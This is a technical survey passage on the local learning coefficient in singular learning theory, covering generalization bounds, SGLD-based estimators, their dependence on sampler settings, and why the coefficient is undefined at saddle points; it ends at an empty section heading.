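For fixed δ, the term Cδ² does not shrink as n grows. A smaller δ reduces it but requires the trained parameter to be closer to w_0. For Cδ² to shrink as fast as the square-root term, δ has to shrink like n^(−1/4). But in the model with mean w³, the best-fitting parameter is typically about n^(−1/6) from 0, so δ² has to be at least of order n^(−1/3), which shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. The term is thus most harmful at very degenerate minima, where λ is small.

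The bound also ranks neighbourhoods, not the solutions inside them. In the regression example, w_1 and w_2 compute the same function and so predict equally well, yet the square-root term is 22 per cent larger around w_2 if the constants are the same. Muta and Imaizumi present the result as theoretical support for the observation that trained networks with smaller λ generalize better. This support covers only the special case where training ends near a global minimum, and they leave other local minima and ReLU networks to future work.

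### ResNet18 under different training settings

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Practitioners have long known that certain SGD settings produce networks that do better on new images, even when the final training loss is the same. Lau and colleagues varied three of these settings, one at a time, and estimated λ at regular intervals during training.

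| Setting varied | Values | Held fixed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

They repeated every run with five random seeds. A higher learning rate, a smaller batch size and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimate of λ and a higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not have been used to distinguish the networks. Varying the learning rate and batch size again, this time with momentum 0.9, gave very similar results. An explicit penalty on large weights also lowered the estimates.

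Nobody knows the true λ of a ResNet18 at any of these parameters, so Lau and colleagues could not calibrate their estimates against it. They therefore compare only relative values within groups of runs that share the same sampling settings. Because they did not tune these settings for each network, some estimates were negative or diverged. They removed these by hand and report that they were rare.

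The batch-size runs also differ in their number of passes over the data. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, so 100,000 steps amount to 32 passes with batches of 16 and 2,048 passes with batches of 1,024. In all three experiments, one change of setting affects both λ and the test accuracy. They therefore show that the two move together, but cannot show that a low λ causes the better accuracy.

### Simple for which model?

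Suppose that SGD does prefer parameters with low λ. To explain why networks generalize, one would also need to know that low λ goes with the kind of function that tends to be right. A construction by Lau and colleagues shows that in general it does not. Their model has a single parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x, w) = w⁸·f_1(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f_2(x),

where f_1 is a simple function, such as the identity, and f_2 is a random lookup table. By any ordinary standard f_1 is the simpler of the two, since a much shorter program can compute it.

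If the truth is f_1, the optimal parameter is w = 1. The error is (1 − w⁸)(f_2 − f_1), which is approximately proportional to 1 − w near that point, so K is approximately quadratic in 1 − w and λ = ½. If the truth is f_2, the optimal parameter is w = 0. The error is proportional to w⁸ and K is proportional to w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16.

If the functions are scaled so that K = w¹⁶ when the truth is f_2, then 56 per cent of all parameters have a divergence below 0.0001 from the lookup table, and 0.13 per cent are that close to the identity. A Bayesian learner with this model therefore needs far less data to learn the lookup table than to learn the identity.

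Lau and colleagues constructed the example partly in response to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. Skalse notes that a large network can fit its training data with many functions, most of which would predict badly, yet training usually finds one that predicts well. The apparent explanation from singular learning theory is that the posterior concentrates on parameters with low λ, and that these parameters compute simple functions. Skalse accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because the connection between λ and simplicity depends on how the model maps parameters to functions. The theory then guarantees good predictions only relative to the prior built into the model, which Skalse calls "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand".

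Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. According to the post, λ is lowest for x⁴ and higher for the constant function 1, so the model is biased towards the more complicated function.

The example does not quite work as described, because λ = 5/2 for both x⁴ and 1 when the inputs are spread over an interval. If the truth is one of these polynomials, K is comparable to the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. The coefficients depend on separate parameters, so their thresholds add. A coefficient that should be 1 contributes ½. A coefficient that should be 0 also contributes ½, because its squared error is the square of a product of different parameters, which has threshold ½ however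 many factors the product has.

Only the multiplicity differs: it is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant function. The free energy is lower for x⁴ by 4 log log n, about 10.5 nats at a million samples. Skalse is right about the direction of the preference, but the preference comes from the second term of the expansion. In the example with w⁸, the difference is in λ itself.

Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the paper by Lau and colleagues, replied in the comments that λ measures the complexity of representing a distribution with the parameters of a given model, and was never meant as an absolute measure of a function's complexity. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalize at all. On why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data, Murfet wrote that the theory only replaces one open question with another, namely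 why λ is low for networks trained on such data. Skalse agreed that this reduction is not trivial and that it matched the criticism.

Lau and colleagues agree that explaining a network's bias towards simple functions by its bias towards low λ would be tautological, and credit Skalse with the point. They still think that λ may depend less on the model for neural networks than for their one-parameter example, because a network's weights act more like a program's source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. This is still a conjecture. Skalse also expects low λ to go with simplicity in neural networks, but regards this as an additional assumption that does not follow from the theory.

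Skalse and Murfet still disagree about the limits of the theory. Skalse objects that it describes behaviour with infinite data, where classical learning theory already guarantees good predictions for well-behaved models. Murfet regards the amount of data the formulas need as an empirical question, and points to the toy model of superposition, where the formulas worked at fairly small n.

Skalse also doubts that singular points dominate when the loss is not analytic. For the loss min(|x|, |y|) on the square from −1 to 1, the optimal set is again the cross, but the area where the loss is below ε is 8ε − 4ε². This area has no logarithmic factor, unlike the one for (xy)², so the centre of the cross has no special weight. ReLU networks can have kinks like this.

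Critics usually object to using Bayesian averaging as a model of SGD, but this bothers Skalse less than Murfet. Skalse considers gradient descent empirically close to Bayesian sampling, while Murfet sees a larger gap.

### Compressing language models

One can also measure complexity by how coarsely a network's weights can be stored before its loss rises noticeably. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* connects this measure to λ with a theorem, an informal argument and an experiment.

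The theorem concerns a sender who transmits n samples in two parts, first a distribution from the model and then the data in a code based on that distribution. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a finite grid of distributions, and the sender picks the grid point closest to the best fit. They give shorter codes to distributions that occupy a larger volume of parameter space. The length of a grid point's code is the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume to the volume of parameters within ε of that point.

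A finer grid shortens the second part of the code and lengthens the first. The total is shortest when ε is of order 1/n, since n samples are too few to distinguish distributions closer than that. By the volume law, the first part then has length λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a bounded term. The total exceeds the length of an ideal code based on the true distribution by the same amount. The proof assumes that the samples are independent and that the model contains the true distribution. Here λ is the coefficient of the whole parameter space.

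For a trained network the argument is looser. Round every weight to a grid of spacing h, so that each rounding cell has volume h^d. If this volume may not exceed the volume of parameters near w* whose loss is within ε of L(w*), the number of bits per weight is roughly

(λ(w*)/d) · log₂(1/ε).

A cell can have no more volume than the low-loss region and still not fit inside it. For example, with two weights and K = w1², λ is ½ and the formula gives ¼·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. But the cell fits only if h is of order √ε, which takes ½·log₂(1/ε) bits for each weight. The formula gives the correct average over both weights if w2, which has no effect, gets no bits, but a scheme that treats all weights alike must give w2 as many bits as w1.

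The experiment used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved at many stages of training. For each checkpoint, the researchers rounded all weights to a fixed number of evenly spaced levels, choosing the range of the levels to minimise the loss. They then found the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Checkpoints with a larger estimated λ needed more levels. Over much of training the relation was close to linear, with an R² of 0.98 for the models in the main figure. Compression by factorizing the weight matrices also worked less well for checkpoints with larger λ.

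Under the informal argument, the number of bits is linear in λ, so the number of levels should grow exponentially with λ, but in the experiment it grew linearly. The tolerance of 0.5 is also far from the limit of small ε. Since log₂(1/0.5) is 1 and λ is at most d/2, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight, which is fewer than two levels. The terms the formula leaves out must therefore account for most of the bits the models needed.

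Both quantities also increase during training, so this shared trend could explain some of the correlation across checkpoints. The researchers still value the result as an independent check on the estimates, because no one knows the true λ of a large transformer and compressibility does not depend on the sampler. The main limitations they name are that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

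## Estimating the local value at a trained parameter

The values of λ for ResNet18 and the Pythia models came from a sampling method that Lau and colleagues derived from the free energy formula. The method requires the network, its training data and thousands of gradient steps, so it works on networks too large for anyone to resolve their singularities. However, each step of the derivation adds an approximation.

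### From the free energy to an average loss

In a small ball B around w*, the free energy is roughly nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n. Solving for the coefficient gives

λ(w*) ≈ (F_n(B) − nL_n(w*)) / log n.

Lau and colleagues call this the idealized estimator. Nobody can compute it for a large network, because F_n(B) is an integral over a ball with as many dimensions as the network has weights.

The first step is to replace the ball with a localizing Gaussian prior centred on w*, proportional to exp(−γ|w − w*|²/2), because a hard boundary is awkward for samplers that follow gradients. The precision γ sets how tightly the prior holds the weights. Under the prior alone, each weight strays about 1/√γ from its trained value.

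They then replace the free energy with an average loss, using a result of Watanabe. Multiply the log-likelihood by an inverse temperature β and define

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the localizing prior. Then F(0) = 0, and F(1) is the free energy. The slope of F at β is E_β[nL_n(w)], the average of nL_n over the posterior at that inverse temperature. The free energy is therefore the mean slope between 0 and 1, and at some β* in between the slope itself has this value. Only one β* can do so, because the second derivative of F is minus a variance and the slope falls as β grows.

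The location of β* follows from the density of K(w) − K(w*) under the prior, which near zero behaves like t^(λ−1), apart from logarithms. The posterior multiplies it by exp(−nβt). The rescaled excess loss s = nβt therefore has a density proportional to s^(λ−1)e^(−s), which is a gamma distribution with mean λ. So

E_β[nL_n(w)] ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ/β,

and this equals the free energy when 1/β = log n. Watanabe proves that β* log n tends to 1 in probability, for singular models too, and names the average at β = 1/log n the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC. Putting it in place of the free energy gives the estimator

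λ̂(w*) = nβ (E_β[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The estimator perturbs the weights in proportion to what the data allow, measures how much the loss rises on average, and multiplies by nβ.

A small β also suppresses sampling noise. In the free energy proof, the noise in the exponent was of the same order as the loss. At inverse temperature β, the noise is multiplied by √β. If the model contains the truth, Watanabe's theorem bounds the standard deviation of the leading error in λ̂ by √(λ/(2 log n)). With a million samples, the bound is 0.50 for λ = 7 and 0.13 for λ = ½. Halving it requires increasing the number of samples from n to n⁴. In regular models, the leading error is zero.

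### A quadratic minimum

Suppose that L_n has its minimum at w* and rises like ½hu² along one direction u. The posterior in that direction is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the average rise in loss is ½h/(nβh + γ), and the direction contributes

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. The contributions of several directions add. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the same formula and point out that it is half the effective number of well-determined parameters, a quantity that MacKay defined in 1992.

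The true coefficient of such a direction is ½ for every positive h, however small, and 0 for h = 0. The estimate interpolates between these two values:

| Curvature h | n = 1,000,000, γ = 1 | n = 1,000,000, γ = 100 | n = 10,000, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| 0.001 | 0.493 | 0.210 | 0.260 |
| 0.00001 | 0.210 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A direction counts fully towards the estimate if its curvature h is well above γ/(nβ), and hardly at all if h is well below it. With a million samples and γ = 1, this threshold is about 0.000014. More data or a weaker prior lowers the threshold and raises the estimate towards half the rank of the Hessian.

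In a large network, the fractions can add up to most of the total. At these settings, a million directions with h = 10^(−6) contribute about 34,000. They should contribute 500,000 if the curvature is real and 0 if it is a rounding error in flat directions. So the estimate depends on the whole spectrum of small curvatures as well as on n and γ.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) found this dependence on γ in experiments that varied only the sampler's settings on one trained model. The estimate followed a log-linear relation with γ at several step sizes. The quadratic formula would make the estimate linear in log γ if the curvatures were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, since each tenfold cut in γ would then bring the same number of new directions above the threshold. The paper concludes that estimates are hard to compare with theoretical values,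 and that they are comparable with each other only if they share the same settings.

Directions flatter than quadratic are more sensitive to γ. For K = w⁴, the gamma distribution gives the correct value, ¼, if the prior is weak. With a million samples, the posterior extends about 0.06 from the minimum, and the prior starts to affect the estimate once γ is in the hundreds. For a quadratic direction with h = 1, this happens only when γ is in the tens of thousands. At γ = 10,000, the estimate is 0.44 for the quadratic direction and 0.002 for w⁴. In general, when K = w^(2k), the prior starts to affect the estimate when γ is of the order of (nβ)^(1/k).

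The quadratic case also shows an advantage of the average-loss estimator over the idealized one. For one direction, the free energy exceeds nL_n(w*) by ½ log(1 + nh/γ). With h = 100, γ = 1 and a million samples, that is 9.2 nats, and dividing by log n gives 0.67. The average-loss estimator gives the correct 0.50 because it does not include the constant ½ log(h/γ). For the same reason, the WBIC estimate of the excess free energy is only 6.9 nats, so WBIC overestimates the log marginal likelihood. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) corrects for this tendency.

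### The sampler

Lau and colleagues approximate the average E_β with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. The chain starts at w*, and each step is

w ← w − (ε/2)·[nβg + γ(w − w*)] + √ε·ξ.

Here g is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, ε is the step size, and ξ is a vector of standard normal noise drawn anew at each step. The gradient moves the weights towards lower loss, the prior pulls them back towards w*, and the noise spreads them out. For tiny steps and exact gradients, the chain's long-run distribution is the localized posterior. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. The losses computed during sampling also supply the average, after discarding an initial stretch called the burn-in.

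Lau and colleagues regard the step size as the most important setting. In the quadratic case with a weak prior, a finite step turns the contribution ½ into

½ / (1 − εnβh/4),

so steep directions count for too much, and the chain blows up when εnβh reaches 4. For their largest networks they used ε = 2·10^(−8) and a million samples. At these settings a direction with h = 250 counts about 10 per cent too much, and one with h above roughly 2,800 makes the chain diverge. Random batches add further noise, but its variance shrinks like ε² whereas that of the injected noise shrinks like ε.

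Short chains have the opposite error, because the chain starts at the bottom of the basin and needs time to spread out. After T steps a quadratic direction contributes about ½(1 − exp(−εnβhT)), so nearly flat directions take longest to contribute fully. For small h this matches the contribution under a prior of precision 1/(εT). The chains for the largest networks had 50,000 steps, so 1/(εT) was 1,000, although the nominal γ was 1. For the ResNet18 chains, with 3,000 steps of size 2·10^(−7), it was about 1,700. At such settings the chain's length limits how far it spreads, and γ = 1 has almost no effect.

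They advise running the chain until its loss stops rising, because even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. In their experiments they discarded the first 90 per cent of each chain. They suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10, because a strong prior overwhelms the gradient of the loss. To check the step size, they use the acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a sampler that rejects some steps to cancel numerical error, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. Their text recommends a larger step when the probability falls below this range, but that must be a slip, since larger steps cause larger errors.

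### What nobody has proved

Lau and colleagues show that the localized WBIC has the same leading terms as the free energy under the Gaussian prior. The coefficient in both is λ̃(w*), which they only conjecture equals λ(w*), under conditions on γ that they leave open.

Some condition is needed because a Gaussian is positive everywhere, so the minimum rule applies to the whole space as n grows with γ fixed. In the reduced-rank regression with local coefficients 7 and 21/2, a Gaussian centred on the solution w_2 therefore gives 7 in the limit, whereas a small ball around w_2 gives 21/2.

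There may be no good choice of γ at a local minimum that is not global. For example, the normal model with mean 1 + w⁴ − w⁵ has a local minimum at w = 0, with coefficient ¼, and a better one at w ≈ 1.325. With a million samples and β = 1/log n, the posterior concentrates near the better minimum unless γ is above about 41,000. But a prior that tight gives an estimate of about 0.0001 at w = 0, so no value of γ gives ¼ if the sampling is exact.

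A real chain with γ = 1 would nevertheless return about ¼, because a barrier of about 6,200 nats separates the two minima and no chain of practical length crosses it. The estimate is correct because the sampler fails to sample its nominal distribution.

The general theory of these samplers does not cover this situation. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) surveys the convergence proofs for SGLD and related methods, most of which require the gradient of the log-posterior to grow at most linearly with distance, or a similar limit on its growth. A linear network with M layers has a loss of degree 2M in its weights, so with two or more layers the gradient grows too fast.

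The chain can diverge even for the simple function w⁴. Without the prior and the noise, a step multiplies w by 1 − 2εnβw². If |w| exceeds 1/√(εnβ), each step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than the last, so the chain diverges. With a million samples and ε = 10^(−5), this happens beyond |w| ≈ 1.2. The posterior keeps |w| around 0.06, so no practical chain gets that far, but a proof about infinitely long chains has to rule it out.

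Hitchcock and Hoogland think guarantees may be possible for bounded parameter spaces. Their own experiments, like those of Lau and colleagues, use an unbounded space, so proofs for bounded spaces would not explain why the estimates work. A central open problem, in their view, is what region a chain effectively explores.

### The reference loss

The theory takes w* to be a minimum of the population loss, which does not depend on the sample. Training instead finds a parameter ŵ that has low empirical loss on one sample, and L_n(ŵ) is typically below L_n(w*). Using ŵ in place of w* as the reference therefore raises the estimate by n(L_n(w*) − L_n(ŵ))/log n.

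In a regular model that contains the truth, the numerator averages d/2. The trained parameter ŵ is the better reference in this case. The posterior is centred on ŵ, so the estimator returns d/2 there, while at w* it is low by a fraction 1/log n on average, or 7 per cent with a million samples.

Watanabe warns against substituting the trained parameter for the true one in singular models, because the gap there can be much larger than d/2. The estimate is off even in the one-parameter model with mean w³, where the gap averages only ½. With a wide uniform prior and a million samples, the estimate averages about 0.155 at the true parameter and 0.191 at the trained one, while the exact coefficient is 0.167. These errors shrink only like 1/log n. Fresh data would avoid using the same sample twice, but ŵ is generally not a minimum of the loss on a new sample, so the estimate can be negative.

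Some estimators need no reference loss. Watanabe proposed running the sampler at two inverse temperatures and dividing the difference in average loss by the difference in 1/β. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, took the limit in which the two temperatures coincide, which gives β² times the posterior variance of nL_n(w) as the estimator. This works because the gamma distribution has variance λ as well as mean λ.

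Imai tested this estimator on a mixture of two normal distributions with data drawn from a single normal distribution, where λ = ¾. Over 1,000 simulated datasets per sample size, the average estimate fell from 0.835 at 50 samples to 0.764 at 1,000. The standard deviation stayed near 0.14 at every sample size, as expected for an error that shrinks like 1/√(log n). Watanabe's version with two inverse temperatures 10 per cent apart had a standard deviation of about 0.9.

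For neural networks, the sampler evaluates the loss on random batches. The noise in these evaluations inflates the variance, which the estimator then multiplies by (nβ)². Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, measures this noise by evaluating the loss on several independent batches at the same weights, then subtracts it.

Cai tested this on K = u² and K = u²v², both of which have λ = ½. The simulated losses contained an unknown constant and random noise with standard deviation 0.002. Each step averaged 64 noisy evaluations, with nβ = 10,000 and γ = ¼.

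| Estimator | K = u² | K = u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss minus the exact minimum | 0.528 | 0.398 |
| Average loss minus the lowest noisy loss on the path | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance without correction | 6.83 | 6.68 |
| Variance with the noise subtracted | 0.576 | 0.431 |

The noise alone adds 10⁸ · 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the uncorrected variance. The lowest noisy loss does not work as a reference because the minimum over a long path tends to be a loss that noise has made too low, and multiplying by nβ turns an error of 0.001 into 10.

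The corrected values are near ½ but should not equal it. For u², the finite step size alone moves the target of the variance estimator to 0.554. For u²v², the multiplicity of 2 lowers the target to 0.425. In terms of γ, Cai's formula for a prior centred on the crossing is approximately

½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577).

At γ = ¼, nβ would have to be about 10⁴¹ for the average-loss estimator to come within 0.01 of ½. No realistic dataset is that large, so at a singularity with multiplicity above 1 the estimator gives a value below λ. The corrected variance is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.096 over five runs on u²v². The correction removes only evaluation noise, not errors in the sampling.

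### Networks with a known answer

Deep linear networks are the main test on large models, because Aoyagi's formula gives their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues generated about 550 of them at random, in six size classes from 1,000 to 100 million parameters, with up to 40 hidden layers. To make the networks degenerate, they gave a random lower rank to half of the weight matrices on average. They tuned the sampler once per size class. In every class, the estimates at the true parameter followed the theoretical values closely. The estimates were also close when the researchers first trained each network with SGD for 50,000 steps and estimated λ at the minimum SGD found.

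Two features make this test easier than a real application. Lau and colleagues generated the outputs without noise, so no trained parameter can have a lower empirical loss than the true one, and the test cannot show the shift in the reference loss that noisy data cause. Also, Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, whereas the estimator is meant to give a local one. Lau and colleagues expect the two to be close for a randomly chosen solution but say they do not know. The solution w_2 of the reduced-rank regression shows that they can differ by half.

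Hitchcock and Hoogland benchmarked five samplers on the same family of networks, with 100,000 to 100 million parameters, over a range of step sizes. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that give each weight its own step size, based on the recent size of its gradients, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly.

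They prefer the variant that uses the scaling of RMSProp, a common training algorithm. When its step size is too large, its estimates are far above the theoretical maximum of d/2, so a researcher can notice the failure without knowing the true value. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used a sampler of this kind for the Pythia models. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used a deep linear network with a known λ to narrow down the sampler's settings before applying them to a related quantity.

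For nonlinear networks the checks are indirect. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared SGLD with MALA, which uses the full dataset at every step, on a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two agreed for dataset sizes from 100 to 100,000, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets. This shows that random batches do little harm at that size, but not that either value is λ.

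Furman and Lau also tested the rescaling symmetry between adjacent layers. The estimate stayed constant as the scaling factor ranged over eight orders of magnitude, provided that they rescaled the sampler's steps to match. In practice the sampler would have to learn that rescaling, and the quadratic formula implies that a Gaussian prior with the same γ for every weight breaks the symmetry in nearly flat directions. They write that the accuracy of the estimates on nonlinear networks can't be assessed until mathematicians derive exact values in more cases.

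Ji and colleagues looked at how far the sampler moves the weights of a Pythia model with a billion parameters. With the usual settings, the draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With a prior strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only the prior. The quadratic formula describes this second case. When γ is far above nβh in every direction, the estimate is approximately nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures, so it measures average curvature and no longer counts directions.

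They instead treat one attention head or one block of the network at a time and compute the curvatures directly. The quadratic formula then gives the estimate at every temperature without sampling. For the remainder, they draw weights only from a region in which the predictions hold, and compare the true rise in loss with the quadratic one on the same draws. Their loss is the divergence from the trained model's own predictions, so the trained weights are an exact minimum. The result therefore describes how tightly the weights determine the model's current behaviour, not how well the model fits the data.

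## Critical points that are not minima

The definition, the free energy formula and the estimator all assume that w* is a local minimum of the population loss, but training need not stop at one, because the gradient is also zero at saddle points. According to one hypothesis, a network trained with SGD learns in stages by moving from one saddle point to the next. Lau and colleagues wonder whether the local learning coefficient could help explain this. That would require a value at saddle points, which their definition does not give.

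### What the definition needs

If K(w) − K(w*) = x² − y², with w* at the origin, the difference is negative wherever |y| > |x|, and a negative number raised to a fractional power has no single value. The integral that defines the local zeta function is therefore not well defined on any ball around w*, however small. The definition also rules out every such ball, because each contains parameters with lower loss than w*.

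The volume law also fails. The set where K(w) − K(w*) < ε includes the region |y| > |x|, which is half of the disc, so its volume tends to half the disc's as ε → 0, instead of to zero. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) writes the coefficient as minus the limit of log₂ [V(ε/2)/V(ε)], the number of bits it takes to specify a parameter half as far from the optimum. At the saddle point the ratio tends to 1, so the formula gives 0. It gives 0 at every parameter that is not a local minimum, because the parameters with lower loss fill a fixed positive volume.

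Two small linear networks have a saddle point of this kind. Each has one input, one output and one unit per layer, and the true slope is 1. Up to a constant factor, K is (ab − 1)² for the network with two weights and (abc − 1)² for the one with three. At the origin both networks output zero and K is 1. The differences from that value are

−2ab + a²b² and −2abc + a²b²c².

In both cases the gradient at the origin is zero, and the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. For the first network, the Hessian of the loss at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and −2. For the second, it is zero because the lowest-order non-constant term of the loss is cubic.

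The origin is a critical point because changing either weight alone does not change ab when the other weight is 0. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (2026) uses "critical" in a different sense, for weights at which the derivative of the map from weights to functions loses rank. In the two-weight network this rank drops from 1 to 0 at the origin, so the gradient of any loss that depends only on ab is zero there, whatever the true slope is.

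That paper argues that learning has an implicit bias towards such weights. It supports this with a parallel to the local learning coefficient, though it calls parts of the parallel less rigorous. The parallel depends on the true function. If the true slope were 0, the origin would be a global minimum with K = (ab)², the cross from the background section, and λ would be ½ with multiplicity 2. With a true slope of 1, the origin is a saddle point and has no local learning coefficient.

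### Taking absolute values

One repair is to replace K(w) − K(w*) with its absolute value. The paper on attention heads writes the local volume this way, but only for a neighbourhood in which the difference is never negative, so the absolute value changes nothing. Without that restriction, taking the absolute value gives an exponent at every parameter, but that exponent no longer measures complexity.

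Suppose the difference takes both signs in every ball around w*. In one of these balls, we can choose a point where it is positive and a point where it is negative. The difference keeps its sign close to each point, so we can join small neighbourhoods of the two points by a thin bundle of parallel line segments. Every segment contains a zero of the difference. If the slope of the difference is at most M, its absolute value stays below ε for a length of at least 2ε/M around that zero. If the bundle has cross-section A, the region where the absolute value is below ε therefore has volume at least 2Aε/M.

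The zeros contain a hypersurface, which has one dimension fewer than the parameter space and separates higher losses from lower ones. A thin layer around it makes up most of the volume, so the exponent is at most 1, whatever the number of parameters.

The bowl x² + y² + z² has λ = 3/2, while the absolute value of the saddle, |x² + y² − z²|, has exponent 1. In the unit ball, the region where the function is below ε has volume about 4.2·ε^(3/2) for the bowl and 8.9·ε for the saddle, so at ε = 0.0001 the saddle's region is about 200 times as large. With a million parameters, a quadratic minimum has λ = 500,000, but a quadratic saddle point still has exponent 1.

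These values also violate Muta and Imaizumi's bound that the rank of the Hessian is at most 2λ. For x² + y² − z², the Hessian has rank 3, but twice the exponent is 2.

The exponent does not single out saddle points. If the gradient at w* is not zero, the difference can serve as a coordinate, and the exponent is 1. In a large model, a point on a slope would therefore count as far simpler than a quadratic minimum, whose exponent is d/2. At a quadratic maximum the difference is never positive, so taking its absolute value gives the same exponent as at a quadratic minimum. Both linear networks have exponent 1 at the origin and differ only in multiplicity, which is 2 for two weights and 3 for three.

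### The free energy of a ball

Another repair replaces powers with the free energy F_n(B) of a ball B around w*. This is defined at any parameter, so one can compute it and solve for the coefficient, as in the idealized estimator (F_n(B) − nL_n(w*))/log n.

For x² − y² on a disc of radius r, the lowest loss lies on the edge, at (0, r) and (0, −r), where it is r² below the loss at w*. If we ignore sampling noise and take a prior density of 1, the integral near these two points gives

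F_n(B) − nL(w*) ≈ −nr² + (3/2) log n + log r − 0.2.

With r = 0.1 and a million samples, the right-hand side is about −9,980, and dividing by log n gives about −720. At ten million samples the result is about −6,200. The first term grows faster than log n, so the ratio has no finite limit.

The coefficient 3/2 in the second term comes from the edge of the disc. At (0, r) the loss rises linearly towards the inside, which contributes 1, and quadratically along the edge, which contributes 1/2.

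A disc that shrinks with n avoids the first term. If its radius is r = c/√n, then n times the difference stays bounded on the disc, and the integral is proportional to the disc's area. With d parameters this gives (d/2) log n at any critical point, whether it is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, because the ball is too small for the shape of the loss to matter. For the same reason, it gives a learning coefficient of ½ at the minimum of w⁴, where the true value is ¼.

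The classical Laplace approximation has a related problem at saddle points. Its bounded term is half the logarithm of the determinant of the Hessian, which earlier work used as a measure of flatness. At a saddle point with an odd number of downward directions, the determinant is negative and its logarithm is not a real number. When the number is even, the formula gives a real value, which can be the same as at a minimum. For example, the determinant is 16 for both x² + y² − z² − t² and the bowl x² + y² + z² + t².

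Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to reinforcement learning. They prove a free energy formula in which the loss is the regret, the amount by which the average reward falls short of the best possible. Their theorem is still restricted to minima, since it assumes a local minimum of the regret and a neighbourhood in which no parameter has lower regret.

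### The Gaussian estimator

Practitioners use the sampling estimator with a Gaussian prior of precision γ, which returns a number wherever one starts the chain. In the previous section, a direction with positive curvature h contributed ½·nβh/(nβh + γ). For a direction that curves downwards with h = −a, this becomes

−½ · nβa / (γ − nβa).

The contribution is negative and goes to minus infinity as nβa approaches γ. When nβa equals γ, the loss multiplied by nβ decreases as fast as the prior's penalty grows, so the Gaussian integral diverges.

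With a million samples and γ = 100, this happens at a = 0.0014. Consider two directions, one with curvature 1 and one with curvature −0.001. The first contributes 0.50 and the second −1.31, so the estimate is −0.81, and the user can at least see from the negative value that something is wrong. If the second curvature is −0.0004, the estimate is +0.30, which looks like the value for a very degenerate minimum. A positive estimate therefore does not show that the point is a minimum.

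In a large network the positive contributions can easily outweigh the negative ones. If 1,000 directions have curvature 1 and another 100 have curvature −0.001, the estimate is about 368, whereas it would be 499 without those 100 directions.

A real loss has a lower bound, so the exact integral does not diverge. Instead, the posterior concentrates where the loss is low. In the two-weight linear network, the curvature at the origin is −2 in the downward direction, so the posterior stays near the origin only if γ is above about 145,000. With γ = 100, it concentrates near solutions with ab = 1, where the loss is 1 lower than at the origin, and the estimate is about −72,000. Even with γ = 200,000, which keeps the posterior near the origin, the estimate is still negative, at −1.1.

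The three-weight network is harder to diagnose. Its Hessian is zero, so the quadratic formula gives 0 for every γ. For a posterior that stays near the origin, expanding the exponential of the cubic term gives an estimate of about −4(nβ)²/γ³, which is −0.02 at γ = 10,000. A chain that starts at the origin will stay there at that γ, because leaving requires crossing a barrier of about 24 nats. Its estimate would be indistinguishable from zero, as if the origin were an extremely flat minimum. But the nominal posterior has nearly all its mass near solutions with abc = 1, and exact sampling would again give about −72,000.

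A nonzero gradient also lowers the estimate. If the loss has slope g in a direction that is otherwise flat, the slope contributes −(nβg)²/γ. With a million samples and γ = 100, a slope of only 0.0001 contributes −0.52, enough to cancel the contribution of a fully determined direction. If the direction has a curvature h well above γ/(nβ), the slope contributes −nβg²/(2h), which is −nβ times the difference between the loss at w* and the minimum loss along that direction. With a million samples, stopping training when the loss is 0.001 above that minimum therefore lowers the estimate by 72.

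### Negative estimates in practice

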